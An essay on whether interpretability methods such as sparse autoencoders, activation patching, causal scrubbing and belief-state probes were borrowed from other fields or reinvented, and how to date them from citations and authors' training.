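# Borrowed or reinvented? Classifying and dating the ideas that interpretability research took from other fields

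## What counts as an import, and why the answer changes its date

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input) and its weights (the numbers it keeps from training). Many of its methods resemble older ones from neuroscience, signal processing and causal inference (the study of how to establish causes from data). An interpretability advance counts as an import if its central idea came from another field, called its source field. If the sparse autoencoder, a tool that interpretability took up in 2022, is an import from the neuroscience of 1996, its adoption lag is 26 years. If the people who introduced it worked it out themselves, it is a reinvention and has no adoption lag.

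Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, broke natural images down into elements of which only a few are active at a time, and these elements closely resembled the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) lists papers on the method, the two earliest of which are from 2022. Whether the 26 years in between count as a delay in borrowing depends on what the researchers of 2022 had read or heard.

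### Probes, patching, superposition, sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain information about some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limit at length in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

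Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to test directly whether the network uses them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves some activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched part of the network carries information about the landmark.

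Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is Korean") than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

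A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a few features drawn from a large learned set. Bricken and colleagues applied one to a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a run that produced 4,096 features, many of them easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Two questions and four cases

Arguments about where a method came from tend to confuse two questions. The first is about origin, or whether the idea came from outside the field. Authors borrowed an idea if they knew the older version, directly or through intermediaries, and used it. They reinvented it if they reached the same idea without receiving it from the older work. The second question is about independence, or whether several groups took the step without help from one another.

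The sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make without access to each other's work. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, the physicist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again, independently of his work. Two teams that publish the same thing in the same year may be independent of each other and still have learned it from the same textbook. Whether scientists worked independently of an older source is therefore a separate question from whether they worked independently of each other, and the possible answers give four cases.

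| | One group took the step | Several groups took it separately |
|---|---|---|
| The authors had the older idea | Single import | Parallel import |
| The authors did not have it | Single reinvention | Parallel reinvention |

Parallel import is the easiest of these categories to misclassify, because it involves both borrowing and convergence. Sparse autoencoders appear to be an example. Bricken and colleagues mention other reports that "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach" after an earlier Anthropic paper on superposition. They also describe their way of decomposing activations as "not new", since it is common in dictionary learning, a part of signal processing that learns sets of building blocks from data. So more than one group arrived at an approach that another field already used. The groups may not have been fully independent, since one of the others, at the AI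 safety company Conjecture, thanks Trenton Bricken for his comments in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. If none of these people had known about sparse coding, the same publications would count as a parallel reinvention.

When several papers present the same idea at about the same time, the timing suggests that the field was ready for it. The timing alone doesn't show whether the field borrowed the idea or invented it, because a field that is ready to borrow an idea is usually also ready to invent it.

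The number of groups that introduced an idea can be as uncertain as its origin. In 2020 Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score how much single neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) contribute to a language model's behaviour. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of causal methods in interpretability, describe this method as an application of the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's measures of causal effect, which makes it a borrowed idea. But it may not be a single import, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lists similar techniques from two other groups, those of Soulos and Geiger, also dated 2020. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether those groups also drew on Pearl and whether they knew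 of each other.

### Five classes for the origin of an idea

A coder (the person who sorts advances into classes) needs more than a yes or no on whether an advance came from another field. Five classes cover most cases.

An idea is classified as direct borrowing if the authors took it from work in the source field itself. According to Mueller and colleagues, Pearl set out the relevant measures in 2001, and interpretability researchers applied them in 2020. If that history is right, the score of Vig and colleagues is a direct borrowing.

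Borrowing through an intermediate field is harder to recognise, because the borrowers may never have read the original work. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders build "directly" on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. The works they cite range from the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field to a 2011 text by Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher. Someone who learned the technique from Ng still borrowed it, but from a later source in a field much closer to interpretability.

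Classifying an idea as reinvented requires some reason to think that the older work did not reach the later researchers. Cavendish's case is strong because his findings were unknown. When the older work was public, the evidence is usually weaker, and a missing citation does not make up for that. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an account of the term "mechanistic interpretability" and the community around it, collects complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. One of them, Belinkov, objected that a paper had ignored about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents. The complaints are good evidence that the newcomers did not cite earlier work, but this is as consistent with borrowing without credit as with reinvention.

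A second problem with those complaints is that the neglected work was itself interpretability. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe two communities that grew up separately and used different terms, and they note that probing existed long before mechanistic researchers adopted it. Under the broad definition of interpretability given above, probing's move from one community to the other is not an import, because both belong to the field. A coder who defines the field as mechanistic interpretability alone would have to record it as one. Either definition is defensible, but the coder should choose one before starting to count.

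The category "resemblance only" covers pairs whose likeness is the only evidence of a connection. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that his group used a kind of sparse autoencoder on brain recordings, for example to separate dopamine neurons' responses to a stimulus into one part for its value and another for its salience. He adds that the method became popular for language models "subsequent to our work". He does not claim that his group's work influenced the later work, and the order of events does not establish that it did. A shared origin in sparse coding would explain the likeness equally well.

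The last class, undetermined, is for cases where some sign of contact exists but does not settle whether the idea was borrowed or reinvented. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a circuit in which either of two components is enough to switch on a third. Patching a corrupted value into one of the two leaves the output unchanged, because the other still switches on the third. Statisticians would call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the state of another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with logic gates (AND and OR) and never mention interactions in that passage, yet they list "causal mediation analysis" among the names for their method, so they had at least heard of the statistical tradition. A coder would have to guess to classify this case as borrowed or reinvented.

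### An advance has parts

An advance has a problem, a method, a vocabulary, and often some proof or theory of why the method works. These parts may have separate histories, and much of the trouble with these classes comes from treating an advance as one thing.

The parts of Conjecture's report are easy to separate by origin. The problem, superposition, came from Anthropic, inside interpretability. For the method, the report cites Olshausen and Field and later work on sparse coding. The group designed the experiment itself. It generated artificial activations from features it had chosen, trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and found "to our slight surprise" that the autoencoder recovered the original features. For theoretical support, the report cites a proof in Wright and Ma's textbook on high-dimensional data that minimising a penalty of this kind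 can recover such features. Classifying the whole report as "borrowing" would be right for the method and the proof but wrong for the problem.

The mathematics belongs to the method part. Bricken and colleagues write a network's activations **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of that feature for the given input, which is zero for most features. Finding such a set of directions is, in their words, "mathematically identical" to the classic problem of dictionary learning. An identical equation would still be compatible with reinvention. What tips the method towards borrowing is that the authors name the tradition and tried several of its classic algorithms before they settled on the autoencoder.

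Vocabulary can make an idea look more or less borrowed than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda list four other names for activation patching: interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, because researchers had used the first term for several different operations. Only one of the five names leads back to the source field, so a reader who went by the name would classify the same experiment as borrowed in one paper and home-grown in another.

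Theory may also arrive later than the method it explains. The quantity behind activation patching is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is some measure of the network's output on input x, z is the component under study, z₁ is the value it takes naturally, and "do" marks that the researcher has forced it to z₂. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) rederived this quantity from causal mediation analysis and found that it contains interaction effects as well as the component's own contribution. In a much-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, the measure either missed or overstated the effects of components that matter only when other components are in certain states. If a coder takes Pearl's 2001 framework as the source of both the measure and this analysis of interactions,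 the measure took 19 years to reach interpretability and the analysis took 25. The second figure is less certain because the 2026 result is partly new work and may not have been available to borrow earlier.

An older example from anthropology shows that people can borrow one part of an idea and reinvent another. Europeans imported Chinese porcelain, and its quality and price gave them a reason to make their own, but they still had to find the right clay and work out how to build the kilns. *Technological Transfer and Innovation in Ancient Eurasia* takes up a 1940 discussion by Alfred Kroeber, who called the result an invention that, "although original so far as Europeans were concerned, was not really independent". In the terms used here, Europeans borrowed the goal and the knowledge that someone could reach it, and they reinvented the method. An interpretability researcher who hears at a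 conference that neuroscientists can separate mixed signals, and then devises a way to do it, is in the same position.

### The lag and the base rate

The adoption lag is the time between the source date, when an idea became available, and the adoption date, when interpretability took it up. This measure can make a field look slow when it had no use for the idea yet. Barez and colleagues mention that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of data, to the internal states of a small recurrent network. They trace the technique to 1901, so the lag is 90 years. But Elman had only published that type of network in 1990. A coder can instead count from the need date, the year interpretability first had the problem that the idea solves, whenever that is later than the source date. Here the need date is 1990, so the lag is one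 year.

The average lag excludes reinventions, because they have no lag. It includes imports that interpretability took up in the year they appeared, and their lag of zero lowers the average.

The base rate is the share of advances in a defined set that belong to a given class. Here, that class is advances driven by recombination, which means transferring or combining existing ideas. Every import is recombination, but combining two ideas from within interpretability also counts, so the share of recombination can be well above the share of imports.

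A forecaster would want both numbers to judge what holds the field back. If most progress is transfer from outside and the lags are long, useful ideas may be sitting unread in other fields' journals. Wide reading may then be the bottleneck, and more of it, by people or machines, should make advances come sooner. If most progress is reinvention, researchers managed without access to the older work, and reading it would at best have saved them some time. Merton's hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" fits the second case, since it implies that someone else will find what one person misses.

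Long lags are weaker evidence for the reading bottleneck than they look, because researchers may have lacked the networks or computing power to use an idea sooner. The network Elman analysed did not exist earlier. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder over the classic algorithms partly because it copes with very large datasets, and they trained theirs on 8 billion data points. A well-read researcher in 2000 would have had neither the language model nor the computing power to do the same. Parallel imports weaken the evidence further. If two groups import the same idea from the same outside field within about a year of each other, one group's ignorance of it would have delayed interpretability by only about a year, even if the idea is decades old.

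## Reading the citation trail

A long lag is evidence of slow reading only if the later authors got the idea from the older work. Their citations are the easiest evidence to collect about this, because reference lists are public and dated. A coder follows the citation trail, the chain of references linking an advance to its possible sources, through drafts and intermediate papers as well as the final publication.

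### The procedure

1. Find the earliest public version. Interpretability researchers often post a preprint or a blog post long before a journal prints the work. *Causal Abstraction* came out in its journal in May 2025, but the authors had submitted it in January 2023, when the preprint had the title *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023). A coder who used the journal's date would put the adoption date more than two years too late.

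2. Check whether the authors cite the older work in that version or only in a revision. A reviewer or reader may have suggested a late citation, which then reveals little about where the idea came from. The 2023 preprint lists causal mediation analysis among the methods its framework covers, but not causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations that other researchers had published in 2022. The 2025 version covers both. The later mention is no evidence that causal scrubbing was a source of the framework.

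3. Note whether the authors name the older work as the source of their method or only as related work. Path patching is a form of activation patching that tests routes through a network, by sending a different input along some routes and checking whether the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, credit its introduction to an interpretability paper of 2022 by Wang and colleagues. They also show that the quantity they compute is "exactly equal" to one that Judea Pearl had defined, the path-specific effect. The credit to Wang is a claim about origin. The comparison with Pearl is only a claim about equivalence.

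4. Follow the chain through intermediate papers. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of language models trained in different languages, introduces path patching with references to five interpretability papers and none from causal inference. A coder who stopped there would call the technique home-grown. The oldest of the five references is to the 2020 work of Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and that paper leads straight to Pearl. The link covers only part of the technique, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Vig's group intervened on single neurons and attention heads and did not consider paths.

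5. Search the text for vocabulary and notation that belong to the older field but come without a reference. An unusual symbol or a coined phrase is better evidence than a common word. "Mechanism" is a poor clue, for example. Mueller and colleagues note that in the causality literature it means a causal chain from a cause to an effect, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the word without holding to that definition.

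The order of the steps matters because each one changes what we can learn from the next. For example, a borrowed phrase in a revised version may have come from the reviewer who suggested the citation.

### Causal mediation analysis, a clean positive case

Causal mediation analysis separates the direct and indirect ways a cause produces its effect. In an example that Vig and colleagues take from Pearl's 2001 paper, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The drug therefore acts both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. An analyst has to separate the two effects to learn what the drug itself does.

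Vig and colleagues treated the parts of GPT-2 as mediators to find out which ones produce gender bias. They chose this approach because probes were not enough, and neither were tests of a model's behaviour, which usually ignore its internal structure. Each term in the medical example has a counterpart in their method.

| Drug example | Language model |
|---|---|
| A patient | A prompt, such as "The nurse said that" |
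| Taking the drug | Replacing "nurse" with "man" |
| Taking aspirin | The activation of one neuron or attention head |
| Health outcome | Probability of "he" divided by probability of "she" |

For the original prompt, the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

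TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find the indirect effect of a neuron, the researchers leave "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes when the sentence contains "man". To find the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but hold the neuron at the value it had with "nurse". They can run the same prompt under as many conditions as needed, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

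The paper by Vig and colleagues passes each step of the procedure. They introduce their methodology as "based on" causal mediation analysis and cite Pearl (2001) there as its source. They put the technique in the title, keep Pearl's example and use his "do" notation for interventions. They also call their own work an "adaption of the causal language and framework", and few authors describe a borrowing so explicitly.

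The preprint dates from April 2020 and was revised that November. According to a footnote in the revised text, it draws "broader connections to the causality literature" than the conference paper did, so some of its references to older work on causation may be later additions. But the main borrowing, from mediation theory, was not a later addition, because the abstract of the conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, already grounds the method in that theory.

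The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland worked on direct and indirect effects before Pearl did. Their 1992 paper, which Vig and colleagues cite alongside his when explaining what mediation analysis is for, defined "pure" effects, which Pearl later called "natural". A natural effect lets the mediator take whatever value it would have had under one of the two conditions, whereas a "controlled" effect fixes it at a value the analyst picks. The lag is 28 years if we date the idea from 1992, compared with 19 from Pearl's paper. The citations support Pearl as the immediate source, because Vig and colleagues cite him for both the basis of the method and the aspirin example. The citation of Robins and Greenland indicates only that Vig and colleagues knew of their earlier work.

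The adoption date could also be earlier. Vig and colleagues mention that Zhao and Hastie used mediation analysis in 2019 to interpret black-box models, but add that this work was limited to simple models and datasets and measured total and controlled direct effects, not natural ones. A coder who counts any use of mediation analysis should therefore date the adoption to 2019, while one tracking the natural indirect effect, which later patching work relies on, should keep 2020.

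### Causal scrubbing, a citation that the authors forgot

In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing whether an explanation of a network is right. *Causal Scrubbing* observes that researchers had mostly judged such explanations with improvised tests. To use the method, a researcher states exactly which parts of the network compute what, then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the statement is true.

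One of its examples is a small model that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D checks whether either condition holds, and the third number is irrelevant. If one input starts with 5, 6, 7 and another with 8, 0, 4, the first number is above 3 in both, so part A's activation from the second input should work just as well in a run on the first. The algorithm makes many such random swaps and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. A hypothesis with two claims about the network preserved 88% of the performance, and adding a third claim lowered this to 72%, which suggested that the explanation was roughly right but incomplete.

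Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been publishing on a similar idea, causal abstraction, since 2020. They start with a simple causal model of how a network might solve a task and match its variables to parts of the network. They then insert a value from a different input into both the model and the network, which is called an interchange intervention, and check whether the two still agree. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the underlying theory to Beckers and Halpern's 2019 proposals, which Geiger's group developed for neural networks in papers from 2021 and 2022. Causal abstraction was therefore borrowed from the theory of causation, with a lag of about two years if the 2021 paper marks its adoption.

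Readers soon noticed that the two methods were similar. In an online discussion of the superposition dispute and of whether AI safety researchers were repeating academic work, one commenter suggested that causal scrubbing might be a rediscovery of the Stanford work. The citation trail appeared to support this. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' earlier draft of the post, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, compares their method with ablation (removing or overwriting parts of a network), causal tracing and work on "heuristic explanations", but its related-work section does not mention Geiger, and the published post does not cite him either. A coder who had only these texts would probably have classified causal scrubbing as a reinvention.

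That would have been a mistake, according to a reply in the same discussion. Its writer said that "we were quite familiar with Geiger et al's work before writing the post", considered it "importantly different", and had forgotten to cite it. Given the "we", the writer was presumably one of the eight people listed on the post. The writer also hoped that a forthcoming paper would correct the omission.

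The post still lacked the citation in September 2025. But Goldowsky-Dill, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing post, and his colleagues cite five papers by Geiger's group in a 2023 paper and discuss three of them. Their paper is about path patching, which they call a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, so it is not the paper the reply promised. The citations show that at least one of the post's authors knew the Stanford work by April 2023. He could have heard about it from readers in the several months after the post appeared, so the citations don't show what the group knew when it wrote the post.

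In the draft, before publication, Chan and colleagues wrote that their hypothesis permits many other "interchanges", where the post has "activation replacements". The earlier wording recalls Geiger's "interchange interventions", but "interchange" is also an ordinary English word for a swap, so the match is consistent with the reply's account but doesn't prove it. The reply also deserves some caution because it came after the criticism, from people with an interest in not looking ignorant, although they did admit carelessness.

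The claim that the methods differ is easier to check than the claim about what the authors had read. A researcher commenting under the post listed several differences. In causal scrubbing, the swaps should leave the output unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention may change it as long as the explanation predicts that change. Causal scrubbing also makes all its swaps at once, while the earlier Stanford papers made one at a time. Another commenter replied that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed most of these differences.

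Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) then compared the two methods in detail with a third, in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. They found that each of the three accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. Garriga-Alonso had co-written the work on causal scrubbing, and the three thank Geiger for his feedback, so both sides had a chance to object. Their result supports the claim that the difference is real, but the Stanford work may still have influenced causal scrubbing, since people often change what they borrow.

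If the reply is accurate, the authors already knew the older idea, so they did not reinvent it in ignorance. Borrowing also requires that they used it, and the evidence for that is thin. They say that work on how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects "strongly inspired" the method, and they give similar credit to the research group ARC's work on heuristic explanations. "Undetermined" is therefore the right class. The case would not be an import under the broad definition of interpretability anyway, because that definition includes Geiger's group in the field. The case is useful because someone in a position to know attributed a missing citation to forgetfulness.

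### How well citations track influence

Three studies from outside interpretability give an idea of how often papers leave their influences uncited. For *Quantitative Measures of Communication in Science*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1986) read fifteen papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well enough to recognise where the content came from. By their count, the papers needed about 719 references to cover the influences evident in the text, and they contained 216, or 30%. The sample was small, and the result depends on the two readers' judgement of what counts as an influence.

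The opposite error is citing work that had little influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen references from their own papers. Respondents reported that 54% of these references had little or no influence on them. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect a substantial influence. This suggests that citations of classics such as Pearl's are more likely to reflect real influence, although authors may also find it easier to remember a debt to a famous paper.

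Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, asked inventors about the earlier patents that their patents cited. As a control, they also asked about a patent from the same technology that the inventor had not cited. Inventors were more familiar with the cited patents than with the controls, so the citations carried information. But perhaps half of the citations did not reflect any apparent communication between the inventors. Patent citations are weaker evidence of influence than citations in research papers, because lawyers and examiners add references that the inventor may never have seen.

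A hypothetical example shows how errors of this size would affect a count of imports. Suppose 100 older ideas really influenced a set of interpretability papers. If the papers cite 30% of them, and those 30 make up only 46% of all the references to older ideas, the full list has about 65 entries, 35 of which mark no real influence. The coder would miss 70 real sources, and more than half of the sources found would be wrong. Nobody has measured these rates for interpretability, and the true ones could be much better or worse. Step 3 of the procedure should remove many of the 35 false entries, since authors rarely name a work as the basis of their method if it had no influence on them, but checking the references more carefully cannot recover the 70 sources that were never cited.

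### Ideas too familiar to cite

Forgetting is one reason for a missing citation. Robert K. Merton described another, which he called "obliteration by incorporation". An idea becomes so well established that people use it without naming its source, and eventually few know what the source was. For example, modern cosmology papers rarely cite Einstein's original work on relativity, though they depend on it. Merton thought this was more common in the natural sciences, where knowledge is highly codified, than in the social sciences.

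Many interpretability papers use borrowed ideas without citing their source. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how far patching shifts a model's predictions with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, but the path patching paper does not cite them. No coder would think the paper had reinvented the measure, because its name includes the inventors' initials, but a coder could easily mistake an uncited idea with a less helpful name for a new one.

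Path patching may be at an early stage of the same process. *The Same But Different* calls it "the most standard and widely-accepted technique" in mechanistic interpretability and cites nothing earlier than 2020 for it. The passage cites the interpretability researchers who adapted Pearl's framework, but not Pearl. One passage can't show how common this is, but it shows that a paper can omit a technique's outside source within four years of the technique's arrival in the field.

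Missing citations affect the average lag as well as individual cases. Old, successful ideas are the most likely to go uncited, and old ideas also have long lags. If a coder dates each import from the oldest work its authors cite, many of the longest lags will shrink or disappear from the data. Textbooks and course notes can help recover these lags, since they often name an originator whom research papers no longer mention.

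### What a citation supports, and what its absence supports

If a paper's earliest public version cites an older work, at least one of the authors knew of that work by that date. If the paper also names the work as the basis of its method, as Vig and colleagues do with Pearl, the coder can record a borrowing and use the older work to set the source date. A mention under related work, or a remark that two quantities are equivalent, shows only that at least one author knew of the work, and the case stays undetermined until there is evidence that the authors used the idea. If the citation first appears in a revision, it shows that at least one author knew of the work by the date of the revision.

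When there is no citation, the coder can record little more than that the authors gave no credit in that text. They may not have known the earlier work, may have forgotten it, or may have been so familiar with it that they didn't think to cite it. A missing citation is stronger evidence of reinvention if the authors would probably have cited the work had they known it, but the case of causal scrubbing suggests that even people who know a closely related method well may not mention it. The evidence for a reinvention therefore has to come from outside the reference list.

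## Using the authors' training and contacts as evidence

When authors don't cite an older idea, a coder can still check whether they could have known it. Their degrees, supervisors and collaborators can establish access, meaning that at least one of them had an opportunity to learn the idea before the advance. Borrowing also requires that they used the idea, which a CV can't show.

To establish access, the coder lists each author's degrees, supervisors, earlier papers and co-authors, along with the people named in the acknowledgements, and keeps only what dates from before the advance. The coder then estimates how many comparable researchers who did not make the advance had the same exposure. Training that few of them had is much better evidence of borrowing than a course they all took.

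Authors should be compared with people of similar general skills. A physics degree may help someone reinvent an idea from physics as well as borrow it, so comparing a physicist only with linguists would make the degree look like stronger evidence of borrowing than it is.

### Belief states in transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applies computational mechanics to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that grew out of chaos theory and information theory. It is the study of what an observer has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

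One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that a random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 knows that the next symbol is fixed but can't tell which it is, because either the 1 or the 0 may have been the random bit. Both observers should give each symbol a 50% chance, but they are in different belief states, meaning that they assign different probabilities to the hidden states of the process. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief state after seeing symbol x is

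η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of each move between hidden states that emits x, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Researchers in computational mechanics call the full set of belief states, with the moves between them, the mixed-state presentation.

A good predictor must distinguish the two observers' belief states, because they lead to different predictions later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected to find the geometry of the belief states in a transformer's activations. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. When they fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states, the fractal appeared. It collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief state went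 with which input, so the linear map alone had not produced the fractal.

At least four of the five authors knew of computational mechanics before they published this result.

| Author | Earlier link to computational mechanics | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Riechers | Student of James Crutchfield, who led the theory's development; two joint papers in 2018 | Publications, interview |
| Sarah Marzen | Joint papers with Crutchfield in 2015 and 2017 | Publications |
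| Adam Shai | Read a paper on it around 2016 | Interview |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Urged Riechers to apply it to AI safety | Interview |

The interview is episode *36* of a podcast on AI safety research (Filan, 2024). Shai and Riechers gave it after the paper came out and after they had founded an organisation to develop this line of work, so they had a reason to play up the theory's role. The joint papers with Crutchfield don't depend on anyone's memory. One of them, by Marzen and Crutchfield, defined the process with the fractal, which the group used to train its transformer.

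The citations also show that this is a direct borrowing. Shai (2024) published the first public version, a forum post with the same title, on 16 April 2024. In it, Shai already derives the prediction from computational mechanics and recommends papers that Crutchfield wrote with Cosma Shalizi and with Riechers.

The authors' careers also help rule out a rival source. In an appendix, Shai and colleagues describe a 2019 machine learning framework by Ortega and others as "analogous" to the mixed-state presentation. A reader who knew only the result could have traced it to either source. Crutchfield and his colleagues developed most of the theory, so few interpretability researchers are likely to have had Riechers's or Marzen's training, although nobody seems to have counted how many did.

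Riechers had access to computational mechanics long before he applied it to transformers. He took a class with Crutchfield around 2005 and later did his PhD in Crutchfield's group. He told Filan that when the group discussed neural networks, around 2016, it dismissed them as "unprincipled". Years later, Gietelink Oldenziel contacted him unexpectedly and claimed that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers and Shai each objected at first that transformers pass information forward through their layers without loops, whereas the theory is about systems that change over time. Riechers dropped the objection when he started to think of the change as happening along the text, from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next.

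The adoption lag is 23 years if counted from 2001, when Shalizi and Crutchfield published a central paper on the theory, or seven years if counted from 2017, when the transformer appeared. Throughout those seven years, some experts in the theory knew about neural networks and thought the two had little to do with each other. Reading more physics would not have helped them, but an interpretability researcher who came across the theory might have tried it sooner.

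### Sorting authors by community

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe apply this kind of evidence to whole communities in *Mechanistic?*, their history of interpretability research on language models. One community came from natural language processing. Its members were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018.

The other community began in computer vision. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set his work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. He and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021. The researchers who joined them often came from outside natural language processing, or from outside machine learning, because they thought AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and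 chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many researchers in the older community didn't know the newer one existed.

Given this separation, some of the citations may plausibly be missing because researchers didn't know the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides for newcomers often start their language model reading with papers from 2021 or 2022. In one guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper instead of the 2020 work by Vig's and Geiger's groups. A reader who learned the method from that guide would have borrowed it indirectly, without knowing where it came from. Jacob Andreas, one of the researchers who complained about rediscovered tools, joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

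Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the related AI alignment community. They assign it to the older community if the lead authors have close ties to interpretability researchers in the Association for Computational Linguistics. Sorting papers by method would miss this division, because both communities train probes and study neurons and attention heads. Andreas suspected that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

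The rule becomes circular when a coder uses it to decide what an author knew. Suppose the coder places an author in the mechanistic community because she has no ties to the older one, infers that she did not know its work on probing, and records her paper on probing as a reinvention. A count of such papers can't show that mechanistic researchers keep reinventing old tools, because the coder used the same missing ties to sort the authors and to label their papers as reinventions. It would be safer to sort authors by something that doesn't depend on what they knew, such as where they published their first paper, and to check their drafts, talks and reading lists for signs that they knew the older work.

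The account of the split by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka adds little independent support, because they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it.

### Whether ideas need personal contact

A coder who looks at contacts assumes that people pick up ideas from each other as well as from print. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in *The TEA Set* (1974) by following laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of high-pressure gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. So few laboratories were working on it that he could interview people at every one. He could also easily tell whether a laboratory had succeeded by whether its laser worked.

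Collins later reported that everyone who built a working laser had learned something crucial from personal contact, not from written sources alone. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he gives the example of a physicist with only a circuit diagram, who would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would know to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

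Collins thought that theoretical knowledge also includes skills that nobody can fully write down, but a study of lasers could only illustrate the point. Feynman diagrams are a closer parallel to computational mechanics. These line drawings simplify calculations in particle physics and need only pen and paper. When Richard Feynman first presented them in 1948, few of his listeners understood him. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser describes how the diagrams nevertheless helped transform physics.

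Kaiser used archives, interviews and more than 500 scientific articles for his book on Feynman diagrams, according to CERN Courier's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2006). Another review, Physics Today's *Drawing Theories Apart*, recounts how the diagrams spread from teacher to student and through young researchers on temporary posts. Many of these researchers learned the method from Freeman Dyson in Princeton. Dyson drew the diagrams with right angles and Feynman drew them with tilted lines, and people who had learned from either man tended to keep his style. A habit like this can be evidence of who taught an author, even if the author never cites that teacher.

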